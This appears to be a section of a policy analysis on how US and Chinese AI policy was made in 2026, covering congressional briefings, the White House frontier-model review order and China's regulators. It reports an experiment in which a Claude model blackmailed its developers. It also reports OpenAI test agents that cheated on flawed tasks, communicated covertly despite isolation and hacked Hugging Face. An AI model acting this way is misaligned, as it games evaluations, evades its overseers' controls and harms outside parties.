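Leach's evidence that these ideas came from the witnesses is less convincing. Nvidia's chief scientist and Senator Cory Booker both compared AI to a genie out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third, so Booker could not have picked up the phrase from that testimony. The phrase is common, and he may have heard it from another lobbyist or from someone outside the industry. Leach also chose representative quotations and did not count how often senators agreed or disagreed with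 the industry, so her study cannot show how far the companies changed anyone's mind.

The number of industry witnesses is also uncertain. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but her list of 21 witnesses places only eight purely in the technology industry and five more with present or past ties to it. One of those five, William Saunders, was a former OpenAI employee who testified as an insider and did not speak for the company. The companies clearly had a large share of the senators' attention, but the senators also heard from people outside the industry.

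Some members of Congress had learned a good deal about advanced AI by mid-2025. At a hearing of the House committee on competition with China, members asked about AI systems that do AI research, independent checks on safety standards, and the possibility of a government losing control of a superintelligence. One brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model had blackmailed its developers. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described this level of awareness as unthinkable a few months earlier. Members often read out questions written by their staff, so the hearing may be better evidence of what some offices knew than of what every member understood.

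A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics on 16 April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, lists worries raised there about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, sexual deepfakes, energy use, and military AI that might refuse orders on moral grounds. Rep. Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Another member asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place.

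Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on their new models' hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports. Anthropic was withholding its model, Mythos Preview, from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI said its session was one of several it had held with congressional committees that week. After a different briefing, on how people get around the safety limits on AI models, Representative Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind."

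Legislators depend on the company that built an unreleased model to tell them about it. The company decides when to tell them, which test results to show and which comparisons to make, and few outsiders can check what it says. Both companies were arranging access for federal agencies, but the committee's staff still heard about the models from the people selling them. When a briefing is classified, staff also cannot repeat what they heard to an independent expert who lacks a security clearance.

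A company that legislators depend on for information may still be telling the truth. Anthropic was warning Congress about its own product, and a firm that wanted only to avoid regulation might have kept quiet. But a warning can also serve a company's interests by suggesting that its product is powerful and that the government needs its help. Competing firms could expose one another's exaggerations, but they have little reason to challenge a claim that makes the whole industry seem important.

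The separate sessions are only weak evidence against a coordinated elite, because companies that shared a plan might still want separate sessions to protect their trade secrets.

Universities also teach legislators' staff about AI. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the program for a three-day course that August, lists 24 congressional staff from both parties. Most of the speakers were academics. The sessions covered data, chips, health care, robotics, energy, law and national security, with an hour on making AI safe and robust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at one dinner, and John Hennessy, who chairs Google's parent company, spoke on the final evening.

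The staff biographies suggest that Congress has some of the same problems as Parliament. One adviser handles AI along with energy, the environment, agriculture, transportation and infrastructure. Other offices have specialists, such as Senator Josh Hawley's policy counsel, whose interests include keeping advanced AI under human control. Twenty-four staff is a small group for a Congress of 535 voting members, although they may pass on what they learned.

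### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were programs that OpenAI was running, largely unsupervised, on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate, two from the testing organization METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what happened.

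Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a system for installing software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

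A legislator who wanted an outside view of the incident had to rely on an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. The researchers spent six days on its premises. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though the researchers say that, except where noted, the report omits nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced some of their wording. They stand by their findings, and their openness about the terms makes the report easier to trust. But Congress could not have counted on such a report if OpenAI had refused to allow the investigation.

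On 10 September Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, which Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that it had kept testing after it detected the behavior, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). Also on 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to judge its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026).

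Hawley's questions show that he knew enough to ask about a particular decision by a particular company. He was no longer uninformed in the way most of the parliamentarians García Martínez studied had been. But only OpenAI could answer many of his questions, so he still depended on the company he was investigating.

The break-in was only one cause of the Senate's sudden interest. It had been public since July, and the three researchers had published their account of it in late August. Two days before Hawley sent his letter, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the company. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report in which people familiar with the talks said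 his resignation was the main reason that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill.

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about the dangers; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who had investigated the break-in. None of them was there to promote AI, and Cotra had seen the evidence herself. But Sanders, who had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence, chose people likely to stress the danger, so senators who attended would still have needed to hear from someone who disagreed.

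Tegmark said afterward that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Like García Martínez, he was judging the success of his own cause. The bills senators proposed that month are better evidence that some of them had changed their priorities.

### Bills that did not reach a vote

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal already had a safety bill and were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on it (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In mid-September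 none of the three proposals had a vote scheduled, and senators told Stanciuc they did not expect any of them to advance (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

Even the effort by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune ran into trouble, though people close to it considered it the only realistic chance of a safety law before the November elections. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections. The only measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a weak one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

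By then, more information would probably not have been enough to pass a bill. Thune was the Senate majority leader, Cruz and Klobuchar came from opposing parties, and all three knew enough about the risks to negotiate one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identifies two other obstacles, which were members' disagreement about what to do and President Trump's opposition to regulation. Overriding his veto would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

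OpenAI was publicly asking for a law at the time. LaCasse reports that on 9 September it urged congressional offices to pass basic safety legislation, and that its head of global affairs called for mandatory national requirements. A company can support regulation in general and still resist the rules that would burden it most, so OpenAI might not have welcomed Hawley's bill or Kennedy's. But its lobbying makes it harder to attribute the deadlock simply to AI companies keeping legislators uninformed.

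In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, but ABC News reports that Congress did little in response. A British parliamentarian, frustrated halfway through a briefing, told García Martínez, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

In March 2026 some of her supporters, MPs from several parties, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft it. The amendment gave MPs a definite proposal to vote on, but it came partly from the same group that had told many of them about the problem. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza and a co-author wrote about it that spring.

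In December 2026, AI bills were still waiting in committee and members of Congress were looking ahead to the new session in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Before the elections, House Democrats had discussed setting up a select committee on AI if they won the House. It would have subpoena power, so its members could demand documents that a company had not offered. LaCasse notes that Democrats on the committees that already oversee parts of AI policy might not support it.

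## How the White House made AI policy in 2026

While AI bills waited in Congress, officials in the executive branch decided how the federal government would treat frontier models. Few people took part, and they did much of the work in private. If a coordinated elite steers American AI policy, this process is one of the most likely places to find signs of it.

### From a hands-off policy to an order on testing

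At the start of 2026, the Trump administration's policy was to leave AI companies alone. A December 2025 executive order had called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In March, the White House proposed a law that would create no new regulatory bodies, as summarized in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). David Sacks, who had helped design this approach as Trump's AI adviser, left the post late that month but kept advising the president from outside.

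The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model changed some officials' minds. Banks warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure to attack, including the Federal Reserve systems they use to send money to one another (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*). In April Bessent joined a meeting between Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk." A Trump adviser said that everyone was complaining, so the problem had gone up to Wiles (Axios, 2026, *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*).

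By early May, several offices were working on AI testing at once. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes three efforts. White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, and some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block their release. The White House cyber office was drafting a separate plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

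Then Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested that new models might need government approval, much as new drugs do. Wiles posted on social media to calm the industry, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, which draws on Politico's reporting.

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, but he postponed the signing hours before the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had phoned him to object, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, had made similar calls. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason: Trump "just hates regulation." According to Semafor, the callers had sympathizers at the National Economic Council and in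 the vice president's office, while OpenAI supported the order. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a few calls were enough to stop the signing, even though the order disclaimed any mandatory authority.

Trump signed a version of it twelve days later. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a form of frontier model review that would work as follows:

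1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model," using a classified test and a classified threshold.
2. The developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

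The order also ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory license. The draft Trump had declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shared the lead in designing the review. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Commerce Department. The May draft had not required them to consult Commerce.

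### Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Less than two weeks after signing an order for voluntary reviews, the administration imposed mandatory restrictions. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version for consumers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling the company to cut off every foreign national immediately. According to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

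Later in June the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. It then loosened the restrictions on both companies over several weeks. By mid-July it had published no official account of why it had imposed or lifted them, according to Bailey. Anonymous officials pointed to Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards. Bailey objects that the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025.

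He calls this "vibe policymaking." Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, used much the same word to Politico, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), and blamed the administration for failing to hire experts earlier. Khan's work for Biden may incline him to judge this administration harshly, but an industry lobbyist also told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process." Other industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them. These companies had access to senior officials but could not tell what those officials would do next.

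### The unpublished framework

The head of the government's main center for testing AI resigned in July, while officials were still preparing the review framework. Chris Fall had led the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for three months, and no one gave a reason for his departure (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). He could have left over a policy dispute, but the cause could equally have been private.

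On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but did not disclose the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over the finished version with staff from invited companies, including Nvidia. Three sources quoted in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said the White House did not intend to publish it.

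Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who had attended the meetings or heard about them. The framework covered models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and left out open models. Officials from several offices would take part in the 30-day review, during which the model would stay in a highly secure environment with detailed logs of who had used it. Within about a day, the administration was considering whether to add open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

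Trump's order had classified the hacking test and the threshold, but not the framework. Defenders of keeping the framework secret said that it touched on national security and would change as the technology did. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the government might need to keep its tests secret but told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works." Fortune (2026) reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favors lighter regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime," and that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, also objected. People who spoke to Semafor said that companies that had not seen the framework might decline to take part because they knew too little about it.

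### The camps inside the administration

By October, officials had used the voluntary reviews for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Wiles and Bessent had worked behind the scenes to encourage this kind of oversight. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, were more wary because they worried that oversight could slow model development and that new rules could reduce competition among frontier AI companies.

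Officials also quarreled over who should be in charge. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) had described the same clash a month earlier in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*.

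Another contest was between Lutnick's Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios. Commerce has stronger legal powers because it contains the export control bureau and the testing center. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026), a source described the science office as a shop of "thinkers" without such authority.

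The two offices hosted a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina at the start of September. Kratsios ran the first day and interviewed Musk by video. Lutnick ran the second and told Axios he had wanted only guests who would come in person. In the interview, Kratsios brought up data centers, a topic officials had planned to avoid because it had become an election issue, according to Curi's source.

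A White House spokesperson called the reported division "fake news" and said Commerce and the science office were leading the summit together. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." In June, another spokesperson had said Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together.

These denials could be partly true. Two officials who want the same policy can still fight over who runs it, so the rivalry between Lutnick and Kratsios is weak evidence against a shared plan. The disagreement over oversight is stronger evidence, because it concerned what the government should do. In September, officials had still not decided whether to create an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. Sacks publicly opposed any new regulator in a speech to the G20 ministers.

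### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to bring this work together. He called it the "Super Intelligence Force" in keeping with his effort to rename AI "super intelligence," so the name does not mean that the group deals only with superintelligence in the strict sense. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the force's leader, Clayton, along with Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal personnel office. The force was to report to Trump and Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Ferguson as its other head, while Curi described Kupor as a co-chair.

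Trump told the task force to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, and to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. It has 120 days to do its work. That period ends in the first half of February 2027, whether it started with the announcement or with the charter the task force adopted in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

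Kupor told Curi that one result might be to divide AI regulation among several agencies, though it was too early to know what the group would recommend. He also said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win, but acknowledged that people in Washington had different views. The administration had always shared that goal, but the task force still had to work out a policy.

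The task force did not include CISA, one of the three agencies that had shared the lead on frontier model review under the June order, as Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run power, water and other essential services.

### After Wiles left

The clearest sign of a coordinator at the center of AI policy comes from The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy After Staff Upheavals*, which calls Wiles the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months and says she coordinated the departments and agencies that dealt with AI. Axios had reported in June that she was not typically involved in AI policy day to day, but had been receptive to Bessent's concerns about Mythos. Both accounts could be right if she mainly settled disputes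 that others brought to her, as she seems to have done with Anthropic in April.

On 6 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles. Whisnant (2026) reported in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* that she moved to Trump's political operation. Her departure left the void that The Information described in its headline. Cairncross left later that month. Miller had reportedly pushed him out on the grounds that he lacked the credentials for the job, according to Matishak (2026) in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*.

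The testing center's position was changing too. It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office, although the center was supposed to be an independent division of Commerce (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, PBS News, 2026). Such an arrangement could help the White House coordinate reviews, but it could also let political staff influence a technical judgment about whether a model is dangerous. Because it is informal, outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

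Clayton ended the month as director of national intelligence, Trump's AI czar and acting national cyber director. A senior administration official quoted in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) said Clayton planned to give up the cyber job once the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official. One former official told Sabin that the changes could concentrate more authority in the White House. Another former official said there was "no cyber leadership team in place" because of constant turnover.

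The task force continued at least some of its work without Wiles. On 3 December, its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the voluntary accord the companies had signed in September, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### Testing the case for elite control

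Someone who believes in elite control could find much support in this record, because a small circle largely settled the government's approach to frontier models in private. By mid-September senior officials had been meeting "almost daily" for months to plan possible guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). They showed a draft of their rules to three companies and kept the final version from the public. Sacks helped stop an order on the day Trump was due to sign it, though he no longer held his White House post. Wiles coordinated the agencies for eight months, and then Clayton took on three powerful jobs.

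This is good evidence of concentrated power. The evidence that these officials shared a plan is much weaker.

The daily meetings were part of what the article's headline calls a "tussle to sway Trump," so the people in them had not agreed among themselves. The administration's actions also conflicted with one another. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Axios that suddenly taking the best American models away from foreign users undermined the administration's own program for exporting American AI. The Commerce Department had no role in the May draft's consultations but was managing the reviews by October. These changes look more like officials reacting to each new model and quarrel than like a plan adapting to circumstances.

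Several of the people who shaped the policy did not keep their posts for the whole year.

| Official | Part in AI policy | Change during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Trump's AI adviser | Left the post in late March; stayed on as an outside adviser |
| Sriram Krishnan | Designed the AI agenda with Sacks | Said to be leaving by the end of June |
| Chris Fall | Head of the testing center | Resigned in July after three months |
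| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff; coordinated the agencies | Replaced by Miller on 9 November |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Left in November |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Became AI czar in October and acting cyber director in November |

Turnover alone doesn't rule out an elite, since Sacks helped to stop the May order when he no longer held his old job. But neither camp passes Dahl's ruling-elite test. Sacks and his allies won on 21 May and lost twelve days later, when Trump signed the order. Restrictions in June then slowed the release of new models, as Sacks's camp had feared, although it did avoid a mandatory license. Bessent, who had been alarmed by the delays, got his order, and leading companies took part in reviews. But the government got shorter access than the draft had proposed, and companies could refuse it.

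The companies did not form a winning side either. OpenAI supported the May order, while Musk and Zuckerberg fought it. By the end of June, both OpenAI and Anthropic had held back models at the government's insistence.

Trump made the final decision in both May and June, so the simpler theory that the president ruled and everyone else lobbied him fits the record better than rule by either camp. But one man is not a coordinated elite, and his change of mind, from postponing an order in May to signing a milder version in June, is hard to explain as part of a long-term plan.

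Lukes's objection to Dahl also applies here. The officials argued about how closely to check new models, but none of those named in the dispute proposed stopping companies from building more capable ones. Kupor described Trump's instructions as a demand that nothing hold up innovation. If everyone with a say accepts that demand, counting who won the arguments will miss the most important decision, which is to let companies keep building more capable models. This shared assumption resembles the common outlook Mills described, and it could speed up AI development without anyone coordinating it.

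### How far to trust the unnamed sources

Official sources establish the main events of the year. The June order is public, Trump announced the task force and Wiles's move himself, and a White House official confirmed Cairncross's exit. But most of what journalists know about the feuds, the framework's contents and the center's new reporting line comes from anonymous sources.

These unnamed sources often had a side. After Lutnick signed the Anthropic letter, a senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "doing a great job." Sources could also contradict one another on simple facts. One told Curi that Musk would have attended the G20 meeting in person if the organizers had coordinated better. Another said that Musk had been listed as a virtual guest for three weeks and that his team had always preferred video. Unnamed sources' accounts of what Bessent or Cairncross privately believed therefore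 deserve some caution.

Reporters also have more reason to write about a fight than about a meeting where everyone agreed, so the coverage may make the administration look more divided than it was. Two outlets that report the same feud may have spoken to the same aide.

Still, leaks have sometimes been more reliable than official statements. In early May a White House official dismissed talk of executive orders on AI as "speculation." About two weeks later the White House was inviting executives to a signing ceremony. That makes the later claim that reports of division were fake news less credible, especially since Sacks had publicly argued against a new regulator.

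Together, the accounts from unnamed sources make it very likely that senior officials disagreed about oversight and competed to control it. The accounts cannot rule out a smaller group whose members agreed on everything and never spoke to a reporter, but that group would have had to accept a cancelled signing in May, unexplained restrictions in June and the loss of the chief of staff in November.

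## Whether China has a central planning group for AI

If any country has a small group that plans AI's course and can enforce the plan, it is probably China, where one party controls the government, the courts and the press. American officials who disagreed about AI in 2026, by contrast, could leak to reporters, phone the president or wait for an election.

Dahl's ruling-elite test is hard to apply to China because Chinese officials rarely argue in public, so outsiders can't count how often each side wins. But they can see who signs the rules, where companies get their money, and how the state treated the country's best-known AI company before and after it became famous.

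### Who has authority over AI

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the China analyst Sheehan maps the party and state bodies that deal with AI. Party commissions headed by senior leaders set the direction, and the bodies beneath them write almost all the regulations. He warns that parts of his map are informed speculation.

| Body | Senior figures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, China's cabinet | Premier Li Qiang | Issues national AI plans |
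| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the office of a party commission | Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, chairs the commission | Writes and enforces binding AI rules; makes companies register and test models before launch |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency | Zheng Shanjie runs it; his patron, Vice Premier He Lifeng, ran it before him | Coordinates AI policy among ministries; influences funding, computing and data |
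| Ministry of Science and Technology, the office of another party commission | Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's top leaders, chairs the commission | Advises the leadership on science; funds major research projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees it | Sets industry standards; co-signs AI rules |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | The head of its arms control department coordinates AI affairs | Leads AI diplomacy |

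The people at the top of this system all know one another, and several sit on the same bodies. For example, Xi chairs the party's economic commission, Li is his deputy, and He Lifeng runs its office.

The NDRC comes closest to being a central planner for AI. According to Sheehan, top leaders apparently gave it the job of coordinating the ministries after ChatGPT appeared and they saw how far China had fallen behind. The government never announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group on AI, but he could not confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works.

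The NDRC's role is also fairly new. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the science ministry led the work on China's 2017 AI plan, while the CAC had a marginal role. The CAC then became the main regulator, and since mid-2023 the NDRC's signature has come directly after the CAC's on key regulations.

### The AI Plus plan

China has a published national plan for AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, directing ministries and provinces to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan set targets of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) leads its implementation.

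More detailed documents followed in 2026. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), posted in January and translated by CSET, lists eight issuing bodies, including the industry ministry, the CAC, the NDRC and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. In May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued opinions on AI agents, which Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes as an attempt to speed up development and tighten security at the same time. A plan for software came out in September, according to zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents.

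The United States has nothing this comprehensive. *China's AI Policies* (2026), which compares the two countries, finds that China's central government coordinates its AI industry more actively, even though that industry is more spread out than America's.

But AI Plus is mainly a plan for using AI. A ministry could meet the 2030 target with modest models in factories and hospitals, and the target includes no guidance on superintelligence. Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the distinction between using AI widely and developing general AI is misleading, because Beijing is pursuing both and now considers general AI attainable and necessary. Part of its evidence is a speech in which Alibaba's chief executive called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The speech is better evidence of what Alibaba wants than of what the Politburo has decided. Jamestown also cites DeepSeek's success in early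 2025, which would suggest that China's leaders were responding to a company's achievement.

### Bargaining inside the system

The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China decided on energy projects in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They found that leaders set broad goals, but ministries and provinces with their own budgets and interests bargained over the details and often altered the result. Scholars call this fragmented authoritarianism. The system is authoritarian because no opposition party or independent court can stop the leadership, and fragmented because the leadership depends on officials who want different things.

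Suppose the State Council tells hospitals to adopt AI within two years. Health officials, who will be blamed for wrong diagnoses, ask for long trials. Industry officials want quick sales, and officials in one province insist that its hospitals buy from a local company. The order stays in force, but how hospitals carry it out depends on what these officials negotiate.

China's rules for generative AI changed in much this way. The CAC published a draft for public comment on 11 April 2023. It would have given companies three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. It would also have made them guarantee that their training data was accurate and required everything their models generated to be true, a standard no company could have promised to meet.

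The final version came out on 13 July, with "interim" added to its title. It now required companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted models that a company or laboratory developed but did not offer to the public. Six other bodies issued it jointly with the CAC, including the NDRC and the ministries for science, industry, education and public security.

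The changes favored companies and researchers, and the new signatories included bodies whose job is to promote technology. This fits Sheehan's account that leaders had decided to put more weight on development. Bargaining probably happened, but outsiders can't tell from the two texts which ministry, professor or company asked for which change, or who got what they wanted.

Scholars have less success when they propose whole laws. Two groups published drafts of a general AI law in 2024. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that such proposals have no legal effect and that most of China's AI rules are still separate measures for particular technologies.

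Sheehan heard that parts of the Chinese bureaucracy also competed for control of an AI safety institute. Foreign contacts had told China in 2024 that it would need one to be considered for a new international network. The eventual compromise was an association of existing organizations, reportedly under the NDRC. It is unclear whether the association has any power that its members lacked.

These quarrels resemble the ones between the US Treasury and the national cyber director, but Xi can end a dispute without worrying, as a US president must, about Congress, a lawsuit or the next election. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, dispute the common picture of Chinese AI as fully controlled from the top. The generative AI rules support them on the details, but are much weaker evidence that ministries could defy a direct order from the leadership.

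### DeepSeek before and after January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American models and apparently cost far less to build. If the Chinese state had been closely planning its AI industry, it should have expected DeepSeek's success and probably funded the company.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Dataconomy (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that he held 84% of the company and that people connected with the fund held the rest. He told an interviewer in 2023 that he didn't want to share control. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money* reported that he was also wary of investors linked to the government because he thought ties to Beijing would make it harder for DeepSeek to win users abroad.

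Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, makes the opposite case in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025). It found that authorities in Zhejiang province had listed High-Flyer as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023, which brings tax breaks and access to subsidies, and concluded that DeepSeek's rise appeared to have support at the highest level. That conclusion goes too far, because hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have the same status. Radio Free Asia also reported that Premier Li had invited Liang to give his opinions at a meeting. The invitation is better evidence that the state had noticed DeepSeek, but Liang attended on the day DeepSeek released R1, so it shows only that officials knew of the company shortly before the rest of the world did.

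The state paid much closer attention to DeepSeek after the company released R1. The Decoder reported that officials in Zhejiang began screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and that employees who worked on models had to hand in their passports. It is unclear whether the company or the authorities ordered the travel limits.

DeepSeek took its first outside investment more than a year later, and the money came from the Chinese government, according to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, May 2026). Liang led the company's June funding round himself, which helped him keep control, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* (The Information) reported that a later round of nearly $16 billion included some of China's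 most powerful state-backed institutions.

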